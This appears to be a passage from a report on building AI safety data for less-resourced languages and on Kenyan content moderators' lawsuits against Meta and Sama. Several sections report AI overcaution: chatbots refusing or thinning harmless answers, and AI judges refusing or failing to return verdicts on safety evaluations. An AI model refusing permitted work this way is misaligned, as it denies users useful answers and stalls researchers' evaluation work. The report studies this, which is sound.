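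### What does safety training cost in usefulness?

Safety training can make a chatbot too cautious. It might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, for example, although this only means stopping a program. Yoon and colleagues tested whether this caution makes chatbots less useful to speakers of some languages than to others. They compared each of four open models with a version without its refusal behaviour. Both versions answered 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts per language, and an AI judge chose the more useful answer.

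The share of comparisons that the version without refusals won, counting ties as half, measures how much refusals reduce usefulness. At 50%, the two versions are equally useful.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in five other languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
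| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

The penalty was higher outside English for only two of the four models, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistently higher. Even for those two, the safety-trained version won more often on average in every language, but its lead was smaller outside English.

For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the disadvantage seems to be linked to safety. On ordinary prompts that sounded harmless, the difference fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Refusals explain only part of the disadvantage. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave fewer practical steps or covered less of the question.

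Yoon and colleagues think that Qwen3's cost is lower outside English because its safety training doesn't take effect there. Their figures give this little support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to about 7% of harmful prompts in English and between 3% and 10% in the other languages.

They also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on data that differed only in 20,000 examples. One copy got English safety data and the other got ordinary instructions in several languages. The loss in safety was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. English safety data apparently changed the model's behaviour most in English, which fits the view that safety training doesn't fully carry over to other languages.

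None of the languages in the study is African, and the least-resourced, Thai, has far more digital text than Wolof. AfriGuard offers one hint about excessive caution in African languages. When Azime and colleagues tested AI judges, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 10.8% of its judgments on safe prompts in African languages, compared with 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all their judgments on safe prompts in both African languages and English.

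## Can translation and AI-generated data replace the workers?

An AI model wrote most of the AfriGuard examples that made small chatbots safer in African languages, and people checked them. AI and translation software can take over much of the writing and some of the labelling, but they are much less reliable at deciding what counts as harmful in a particular place, the work that depends most on native speakers.

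### AI feedback in place of human labels

The best-known early attempt to do without human labels for harm was *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a chatbot using a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one using one of 16 principles. The researchers used these choices to train a third model to score answers, then trained the chatbot to write answers that scored well.

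AI made 182,831 of these comparisons. At one minute each, people would have needed about 3,000 hours, which would cost about $55,000 at $18 an hour. Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on the AI's comparisons less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But AI replaced only the human labels for harm. People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, made 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more helpful, and tested the finished chatbots.

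*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as much cheaper than human feedback and easier to scale. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but more biased. If three annotators misread different posts, a majority vote corrects many of their errors. But a model that doesn't know *aboki* can be an insult will make the same mistake in every post that uses it as one, and a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" won't help.

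### What translation leaves out

Translation saves people from writing new prompts in each language. To build the XSafety test, Wang, Tu and colleagues (*All Languages Matter*, 2023) took 2,800 queries, most of them from a Chinese dataset, and produced versions in ten languages. They used Google Translate for the first draft, and professional translators then changed 15.5% of the translations in a first round of proofreading and 3.4% in a second.

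The proofreading cost $3,000. If that was the total, it comes to about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translations, or 24 seconds of work at $18 an hour. The translators must have either been paid much less than $18 an hour or read very quickly. Wang and colleagues also chose languages that chatbots could already handle, such as Spanish, French and German, which are easy for translation software.

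To make the test suit every language, the team removed queries tied to China, such as one about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They also asked the translators to adapt anything that wouldn't be harmful in the target culture. This makes scores easier to compare, but it leaves out harms specific to China without adding any specific to, say, Bangladesh. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) argues that translated tests mostly measure how well safety learned in one language carries over to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns against treating multilingual testing as translation alone.

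Translation can also go the other way, turning posts into English for an English classifier. The evidence is mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one study in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers in most less-resourced languages, and a Singapore project in which simply translating the training data made a classifier worse.

*ALTO* tested an English hate speech classifier on translated posts. The classifier found 47% of the gender-based abuse in the Swahili posts, more than either of two models that read the Swahili directly. But it missed 16 of the 20 Swahili posts (80%) that treated women as objects, compared with 27% of such posts in Arabic. The Swahili translations may have lost more of the meaning, though the two languages' posts were also different. Annotators who checked 20 translations per language found that the translation software often missed recent slang and veiled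 abuse.

### Generating and adapting data

AI can also produce the labels, which makes very large datasets possible. For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues built a training set of 1.91 million prompts and answers in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an existing dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. AI models labelled the English items, and the team copied those labels to the translations.

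Three annotators per item checked 50 items in each of 16 languages and gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the majority label for the English original (an alpha of 0.94), so translation apparently changed few labels. But the same annotators judged both versions and may have given them the same label for consistency. They agreed much less with one another about what was harmful (an alpha of 0.46). A sample of 50 is also too small to estimate one language's error rate precisely. If five of the 50 labels were wrong, the true error rate for that language could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%.

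In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to make translated data fit the local culture. One AI model picked out the English prompts that referred to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture. For example, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for one about Sikhs. Google Translate then translated everything into eight languages.

The resulting guard model averaged 82.78 across eight tests, compared with 81.69 for one trained on plain translations. The gain is small, though several of the tests were themselves translations and may not measure cultural knowledge. Some of the rewriting was superficial, and the model doing it sometimes returned the text unchanged.

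A filter also limited what a model could learn from the data. Four AI models labelled each rewritten prompt, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original prompt's label. This removes mistakes, but it also removes any prompt that is harmless in the United States and harmful in Thailand, and local knowledge matters most for those prompts.

The newest method, from October 2026, covers 60 languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) start with a harmful English prompt and have an AI model replace the dangerous words with labelled blanks. For example, a request to buy heroin would become a request to buy an "illicit substance". The model translates this template, then fills the blank with a different drug, a local drug, or something harmless such as aspirin. Other AI models check the results.

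Templates avoid the problem that well-aligned models often refuse to translate or rewrite harmful prompts. Joshi and colleagues faced the same problem, and chose their rewriting model and Google Translate partly because neither refused.

Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, or about 720 for each original, so the set has many variations on a fairly small number of ideas. They made a separate test set in 60 languages from another 200 English prompts. The local versions were still useful because they exposed failures that the generic ones missed. In the same template, local and generic words caused harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful requests that worked with one kind of word worked with both.

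Training on the data also reduced the share of harmful prompts that Apertus-8B, an open model, answered unsafely, from 10.3% to 1.4% on the HarmBench-based test. The model refused fewer harmless prompts too, but its score on a maths test dropped from 63 to 51. The same method produced the training data and the HarmBench-based test, so the safety improvement may be smaller on prompts that people write. On the native speakers' prompts from Aakanksha and colleagues, Apertus's unsafe score was already only 0.7 before the training, and it fell to 0.1.

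In a small study, safety experts agreed with 91% of the prompts' "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened request still seemed harmful to them. A chatbot trained to answer every prompt labeled harmless might learn to answer some that it should refuse.

| Data | Size | Languages | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 1.91 million items | 17 | 50 items in each of 16 languages |
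| Joshi and colleagues | 386,661 items | 9 | A small subset of the adaptations |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | About 2 million prompts | 60 | 600 judgments in 11 languages |
| Azime and colleagues | About 19,700 prompts | 10, plus English | Every prompt |

### How AfriGuard divided the work

AfriGuard is about a hundredth the size of the two largest datasets, but people took part in nearly every stage of making it. Azime and colleagues first drew up ten risk categories from an existing safety test, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and advice from two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa.

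The AI model Grok 3 then wrote roughly 500 scenarios in English for each language, each based on a given country and type of risk. The team chose Grok 3 after trying several models, because some lacked current information about the African countries and some refused to write about sensitive topics such as ethnic violence or fraud.

Three native speakers then rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity. They judged about 85% of the Wolof scenarios plausible, compared with about 99% of the others. Grok 3 may know less about Senegal, or the Wolof reviewers may have been stricter. Those reviewers were also reading the scenarios in English, in a country where French is the official language.

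Grok 3 also wrote the prompts, which native speakers labelled. It wrote the answers after being told which prompts to refuse. Google Translate then translated the prompts and answers into the African languages. Annotators corrected unnatural or inaccurate wording and checked that harmful requests were still harmful and refusals were still refusals.

Using AI spared people from inventing about 1,000 harmful prompts per language, but they still had to read them. Each annotator saw a harmful prompt once to label it and again to categorise it, and someone also had to check the translation. Not having to invent the prompts is a real benefit if inventing them is more distressing than reading them, as some red teamers suggest, but a smaller one if repeated reading does the damage.

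Azime and colleagues also made a larger version, AfriGuard-XL, with English examples for 40 countries and no human annotation. They trained their guard model on both versions together, so the model's results don't show how much the human checks helped. Comparing a model trained on checked data with one trained on the same amount of unchecked data would show this.

### Learning from English answers

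Self-distillation removes the need for written answers in each language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The student receives a harmful query only in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives it in English, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's.

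Some words matter more than others, especially at the point where an answer turns into a refusal. The method therefore gives each word a weight:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a 10% chance, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The weight falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045 if the student already gives that word a 95% chance. The student therefore learns most from cases it would not refuse but the teacher would refuse with confidence.

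The training queries came from XSafety, so the method still relied on its translators. Qin and colleagues trained on four languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) and tested ten. They report that self-distillation beat older methods that require written answers, and that it also worked in languages left out of the training. On one test, Qwen3-8B answered 95% of harmful Swahili prompts unsafely, and the older methods left that figure between 94% and 96%.

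Self-distillation can only pass on abilities the teacher model already has. A model that refuses to help build a bomb in English can learn to refuse in Bengali too. But if the teacher doesn't recognise a local slur even with an English translation beside it, someone who knows the slur still has to supply an example.

### Can AI judge the results?

Using an AI judge to assess a chatbot's answers avoids the need to hire someone who speaks the language. But AI judges have their own safety training, and some refuse to make the assessment. Azime and colleagues retried each blocked judgment up to three times and counted those that still failed.

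| Judge | Failed on unsafe prompts, English | Failed on unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that this problem is avoidable. With the other two judges, an evaluator who ignored the missing verdicts could get a badly misleading result. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help on 200 of 1,000 unsafe prompts. If the judge returns no verdict on 360 of the 1,000 answers, including 150 of the harmful ones, the evaluator sees 50 harmful answers among 640, a failure rate of about 8% instead of 20%.

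AI judges can give wrong verdicts. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge answers translated into English, and human reviewers found its verdicts correct 88.5% of the time. The reviewers were chosen for their English, so they may have missed harm that the translation hid.

The human check of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts for AfriGuard was better in this respect because it covered answers in three African languages. But the reviewers had to say whether they agreed with the judge, and people may accept a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves.

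Researchers can also compare judges. Qin and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other models and got consistent rankings of the methods. Neuwinger and colleagues found that two judges from another model family supported the direction of their main results on 5,000 answers. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one judge's quirks, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because models trained on similar text may have the same gaps in local knowledge.

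That matters if a project wants people to check only the items on which two judges disagree. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of 2,000 prompts:

| | Judges' errors are independent | Judges share most of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Judges disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Prompts that people check | 360 | 80 |
| Wrong labels that nobody checks | 20 | 160 |

When the AI judges make the same error on a prompt, they agree, so people don't review it. The project spends less on review, but the error stays in the data. To find such errors, people also need to check a random sample of the prompts on which the judges agree.

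### Choosing what people label

Active learning, the method *ALTO* used to pick posts for labelling, still relies on human labels but is meant to require fewer of them. The researchers retrain the model after each batch of labels and use it to help choose the next batch.

The team had no labels when they chose the first batch, so they used software to group similar posts and took examples from across the groups to give annotators a wide range. They chose the second batch by comparing unlabelled posts with the labelled ones. For later batches, they trained a language model and used its uncertainty to choose posts. In Swahili, the first two batches totalled 187 posts and the later batches totalled 855.

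Across the three languages, the team collected about 19,100 posts and had annotators label 3,022 of them, or 16%. Having two annotators label each remaining post, at a minute per post, would have taken another 537 hours and cost about $9,700 at $18 an hour. The annotators also avoided reading some 16,000 posts, many of which were probably abusive because the team had collected them through abuse reports and keyword searches.

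The models trained on these labels found much more abuse than existing models did, but *ALTO* didn't compare them with a model trained on 3,022 randomly chosen posts. Some of the improvement might have come from simply having labelled data.

### Who can still do the work?

AfriGuard's checks would take about 425 hours per language at the speeds assumed earlier. If native speakers instead wrote everything in their own language, taking 10 minutes per scenario and 15 minutes per prompt and answer, the total would be nearly twice as high, even though they wouldn't need to rate AI-written scenarios or correct translations.

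| Work for one language | People write and label everything | AI drafts, people check everything | AI drafts and labels, people check a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenarios | 83 hours | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 2,000 prompts and answers | 500 hours | 167 hours | 17 hours |
| Safety labels and risk categories | 233 hours | 233 hours | 23 hours |
| Total | 817 hours | 425 hours | 43 hours |
| Cost at $18 an hour | $14,700 | $7,650 | $765 |

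The last column understates the full cost because it leaves out the language lead. If the lead still works 500 hours at the same wage, the full cost is $16,650 when people check everything and $9,765 when they check a tenth. Cutting annotators' hours by 90% therefore cuts the total cost by only 41%. AI saves less on a small dataset because much of the money goes on finding and organising people, and a project still needs some of them to check a sample.

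The remaining work also requires skills that fewer people have. AfriGuard's drafts were in English, so a checker had to read English well, know the local language and recognise what was plausible in the country. Someone who speaks only Oromo could write a harmful prompt or label a post, but couldn't compare an Oromo translation with its English original. Neuwinger and colleagues looked for safety experts who were native or fluent speakers, and their study so far covers 11 of the 60 languages, with one or two people for each.

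Checkers can correct what AI has written but may not notice that local harms are missing. A project could therefore have AI draft prompts about harms that people anywhere would recognise and pay native speakers to write the local ones. If local harms made up 19% to 49% of a 2,000-prompt set, as in the Arabic and Filipino sets from Aakanksha and colleagues, speakers would write 380 to 980 prompts. At 15 minutes per prompt and answer, that would take 95 to 245 hours.

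## What can workers, courts and lawmakers change?

Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have been suing Meta and its vendor Sama since 2022. They have won the right to take Meta to court there, but by April 2026 the main hearing still had no date. That month Meta ended a major contract with Sama, and in November Sama was closing down.

### The lawsuits in Nairobi

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, filed the first suit in May 2022. He had tried to form a trade union and lost his job soon afterwards. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he accuses Meta and Sama of forced labor, human trafficking through misleading job advertisements, and failing to provide enough mental health support. Besides compensation, he wants outsourced moderators to get the same health care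 and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Sama denies the allegations and says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and cut about 200 jobs. A group of moderators, which eventually grew to about 185, sued in March. They said the companies were punishing them for Motaung's case, and that Meta had told Majorel, the Luxembourg vendor taking over the work, not to hire them. Sama replied that it hadn't singled anyone out because it was abolishing every moderator's position.

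Meta mainly argues that it isn't based in Kenya and never employed the moderators. Motaung's lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because the moderators worked in Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. The labor court ruled in February and April 2023 that Meta could face trial in Kenya, and the Court of Appeal upheld both rulings in September 2024. These rulings did not decide whether the claims are true.

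In June 2023 a judge went much further, issuing interim orders meant to last until the trial. The Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) lists them. He barred the companies from dismissing the moderators and extended contracts that were about to expire. He also ordered proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling" and treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer.

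The Court of Appeal cancelled these orders on the day it let the case against Meta go ahead. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that the judges thought it unfair to issue the orders before hearing the companies' side. Sama's lawyer had argued that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for insomnia. Three months after the judgment, the Guardian reported more than 140 PTSD diagnoses. The moderators could still sue Meta, but they lost the orders' protection while the case was pending.

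The moderators' settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, MyJoyOnline reports. The labor court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her sworn statement, which the moderators call misleading. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) says they dispute her claim that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them.

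Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former workers have since sued. Some labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses. The plaintiffs want the court to annul their non-disclosure agreements, and they say an exit form forbids them to discuss the work for five years. If they win, former annotators could speak more freely to therapists and to researchers who study the work.

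Reports differ on how much money the workers want. Muthoni gives a total of 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) for the 30 workers, or 100 million each, but 100 million each would total only 3 billion. Odongo attributes the 3.6 billion to almost 190 moderators in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (2026). AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) gives the amount the moderators are seeking as $1.6 billion.

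### Did the lawsuits close Sama?

On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. In November, Perrigo reported that Sama had told its creditors in a letter that it was liquidating, citing the lawsuits.

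Sama's explanation is plausible, since years of litigation are expensive and a $1.6 billion claim could deter lenders and clients. But losing Meta would have hurt Sama badly even without the lawsuits. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) traces the relationship to 2017, when Meta gave Sama data-labelling work that employed about 1,500 people.

Meta's reason for leaving is also disputed. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reports a Kenyan workers' organisation's claim that Meta ended the contract because workers had spoken out about the footage. Meta had not directly addressed the accusation. A Sama vice president said only that changes in client programmes are normal in the industry. The lawsuits alone are a weak explanation, because Meta kept buying labelling from Sama for three years after a court first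 ruled that Meta could face trial in Kenya.

Meta has also left a vendor in Spain, where labor law is much stronger. In 2025 Telus closed its moderation centre in Barcelona after losing Meta's contract, and a lawsuit there sought to annul 2,062 redundancies. Spanish courts can annul an unlawful mass dismissal and order the employer to reinstate the workers with back pay. The Kenyan moderators have won less than this, but a vendor that has lost its client has little work for reinstated workers.

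Sama's liquidation makes the rulings on Meta more important. If the moderators win against Sama alone, they may have to compete with its other creditors for its remaining assets. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab wants tighter regulation of outsourcing because workers are left pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited from their work is out of reach.

### What happens to a language when its moderators lose their jobs?

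Sama's moderation hub covered much of eastern and southern Africa. When it closed in 2023, Meta said it would make sure there was "no impact on our ability to review content", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Outsiders can't easily check this because the EU's staffing reports leave out African languages, and Meta's total number of reviewers wouldn't show whether it had lost its Tigrinya speakers.

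Moving the work can reduce coverage even if the new centre is as large as the old one. Tech-ish says that Meta's moderation reportedly moved to Accra, Ghana, through the vendor Teleperformance. Far fewer people speak Amharic or Somali there than in Nairobi, so a vendor would have to bring speakers in or send posts in those languages elsewhere. New moderators also need time to learn the rules and the slang. The old team's decisions remain useful for training software, but they won't include insults that appear after the team leaves.

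Protecting the existing moderators' jobs could also have interrupted coverage. The June 2023 orders barred Meta from hiring replacements through Majorel, which had already begun training new staff. Majorel told the Court of Appeal that the orders stopped its business in Kenya and 25 other countries. But the judge had allowed Meta to use a new vendor if the existing moderators kept their jobs on the same or better terms. Meta could have avoided a gap by paying for both teams during the handover.

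The 2026 layoffs probably mattered less for language coverage. AP reports that Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta and was labelling data for AI, although *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) describes the contract as covering both moderation and labelling. Labelling video from smart glasses doesn't necessarily produce safety data in Swahili. Measuring the effect of either closure would require Meta to publish how many people reviewed each language before and after it.

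### Organising across vendors

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed the African Content Moderators Union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says they wanted to defend their rights and improve their working conditions, and that the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. The Data Labelers Association has organised Kenyan annotators since 2025, including people who work through online platforms and have no employer to bargain with. It campaigns for fair pay, proper contracts and mental health support.

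These groups are small. The union's founding members would be about 0.4% of the 35,000 people who work in outsourcing in Kenya, although most of those people do other kinds of work. So far, moderators have made more progress in court than in negotiation. A vendor can agree to better conditions only if its client pays enough to cover them, and the client doesn't take part in the negotiations.

Annotators in less-resourced languages may have more bargaining power than those who label English. A client can move English work from Nairobi to Manila, but it can't easily replace most trained Oromo annotators. If those annotators acted together, the client would have to negotiate or do without Oromo labels. But a company that earns little from Oromo speakers may find it easy to do without them.

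### Laws that stop at the border

Most new rules on this kind of work concern online platforms that treat workers as independent contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees if the facts show the platform controls them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, has been negotiating a global convention on platform work. In Kenya, a 2024 Senate bill would make the outsourcing company, not its client, liable for workers' claims.

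| Law | Stage | Does it reach an annotator employed by a vendor in Kenya? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it | No, it covers only work done in the EU |
| ILO convention on platform work | Members agreed in 2025 to negotiate a binding text, with adoption planned for June 2026 | Only if Kenya ratifies it and the vendor counts as a platform |
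| Kenyan employment law | In force | Yes, and courts have let moderators sue the foreign client too |
| Kenyan Senate bill on outsourcing | Proposed in 2024 | Yes, but it would protect the client |

The EU directive could benefit an annotator in Madrid who works through an American platform, but not one in Nairobi who does the same tasks for a European client.

Even if the platform rules applied in Kenya, they would do little for people like Sama's staff, who were already employees. Kenya's Employment Act required Sama to give them formal notice of redundancy. Workers on Remotasks, a labelling platform, had less protection. Nation's *Why civil society wants foreign digital firms probed* reports that Kenyan groups complained about the sudden closure of these workers' accounts. Employee status would help the Remotasks workers, but Sama's former staff need someone to pay their claims after their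 employer has gone.

The Kenyan government has a reason to protect clients. Citizen Digital's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* cites a consultancy's estimate that the country's 35,000 outsourcing jobs could grow to 100,000 within three or four years with government help. It also reports that the ruling against Meta worried many people in the industry. The Senate bill might reassure foreign companies, but Sama's liquidation shows the risk of making vendors solely liable, because workers would have no one else to claim from if their vendor ran out of money.

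A law could instead require companies that buy the data to check working conditions at their suppliers abroad. The EU has a due diligence directive of this kind for very large companies, but lawmakers have narrowed and delayed it.

### Better terms in contracts

Without waiting for a new law, a buyer could write a minimum wage, a daily limit on disturbing material and a right to counselling into its contract with a vendor. Meta says it already requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard in their markets and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. Workers can't easily enforce such terms if they aren't party to the contract or can't see it.

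The time allowed per item belongs in the contract too. According to the court records that Odongo describes, moderators at first had 70 seconds to review a post, and managers later cut this to 50. At the $2.20 an hour that the moderators say they earned, the wage cost per decision is:

- at 50 seconds, 72 decisions an hour and 3.1 cents each
- at 70 seconds, 51 decisions an hour and 4.3 cents each

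Restoring the extra 20 seconds would therefore cost 1.2 cents per decision in wages. Whether it would prevent many mistakes is unknown, but a company could test this cheaply by giving some moderators more time and comparing their decisions.

A contract could also require the client to pay if it leaves. Vota cites pay of about $301 a month at Sama's delivery centre. At that rate, three months' pay for all 1,108 workers would have cost about $1 million. If the client had set this money aside at the start, the workers could have collected it even after Sama became insolvent. Money set aside in advance could also keep counselling going. In 2023 Sama offered the moderators it dismissed 12 months of mental health support, but a vendor in liquidation may not be able to keep such a promise.

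Publicity can pressure buyers who won't accept these terms voluntarily. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, has evaluated Sama, Appen and Humans in the Loop so that clients and investors can compare their labor practices. This works only if clients care about the scores. According to Vota, clients once told researchers that a vendor's social benefits were "the cherry on top", which suggests that price and quality came first.

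Researchers could improve their own part of the market at almost no cost. A conference or journal could require every dataset paper to report the hourly rate, the country, the hours of paid work and any unpaid training, rather than accept vague phrases such as "international wage standards". This would make annotators' pay much easier to compare across research projects. The rule wouldn't reach companies that keep their data private, and some teams might publish without mentioning their annotators.

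### Grants, volunteers and royalties

Grants can pay for languages that companies ignore. The Lacuna Fund, which supported AfriHate, AfrIFact and AfriGuard, started in 2020 with $4 million. An AfriGuard-sized dataset in one language would cost about $16,650 at $18 an hour, including a language lead for three months, so $4 million could pay for about 240 of them. Grants are less suited to ongoing work. Slang changes and platforms need new labels every year, but a project team usually breaks up when its grant runs out.

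Volunteers cost less than paid workers but aren't free. If each of Aya's 204,114 prompt-and-answer pairs took five minutes, the contributors gave about 17,000 hours, worth roughly $306,000 at $18 an hour. The organisers still had to recruit, coordinate and check them. Asking volunteers to read abusive text is harder to justify than asking them to write about food or history, because no employer is responsible for their care afterwards.

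Karya, a non-profit in India, tries to raise pay for data work. It sells speech and text data in Indian languages to technology companies, pays workers at least $5 an hour and gives them royalties when it resells their data. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya had paid nearly $800,000 to about 30,000 people. That averages about $27 each, little more than five hours' pay at the minimum rate. The hourly rate is high for rural India, but for most participants the work added only a little to their income.

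Royalties also suit safety data poorly. Karya can sell recordings of spoken Marathi to several companies, but researchers usually publish safety datasets for free so that anyone can test a model on them, and a free dataset earns no royalties. Annotators on such projects would do better with a higher upfront wage.

### Would higher standards cost jobs?

Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, argued that paying people much more than the going rate would "distort local labor markets". Nurses or teachers, for example, might leave their jobs to label data. Such distortion seems unlikely to matter much in Nairobi, where the 1,108 workers Sama made redundant were a tiny part of a city of more than four million people. It could matter for a small language, since the people best qualified to label Wolof may also be the ones who teach or translate it.

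The better argument is that clients will leave and workers will lose jobs that help them. Vota describes a randomised trial in which the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar followed 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Training combined with a referral to a job at Sama raised monthly earnings by 37% and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points, relative to a comparison group. People who got only the training had no measurable gains after two and a half years. The benefit evidently came from the job, so losing it would harm workers. But the trial took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract, and it can't show how 1,108 people fare when they all look for work in the same month.

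Higher pay doesn't always reduce employment, however, and a minimum wage can increase it where few employers compete for workers. In the earlier monopsony example, a project turned down a fourth annotator who wanted $7 an hour, because it would have had to give the other three a raise. With a minimum wage of $7, the other three would already earn that much, so the fourth would add only $7 an hour to the project's costs and would get the job. A minimum of $11 would eliminate all four jobs, since an hour of labelling is worth only $10 to the project. Nobody has measured how high a minimum wage could go before it reduced employment among annotators in Kenya.

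Workers' pay is also a small part of what clients are charged. Doubling a Sama agent's take-home pay on the OpenAI contract would have added about 11% to the fee. An increase of that size might lose a vendor a contract for English labels to a cheaper competitor, but this is less likely in a language that few vendors can offer. The greater danger in those languages is that the client stops buying labels altogether, so grants may be needed as well as labor standards.

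A company can budget for a minimum wage or three months' severance, but not for a legal claim that could be $28 million or $1.6 billion. Kenya could give clients more certainty by making them pay into a compensation fund and limiting their liability if they meet agreed standards. Workers would give up the chance of a very large award in return for money they could collect without four years in court. The limit would have to not apply when a client broke the standards, or companies would have little reason to follow them.
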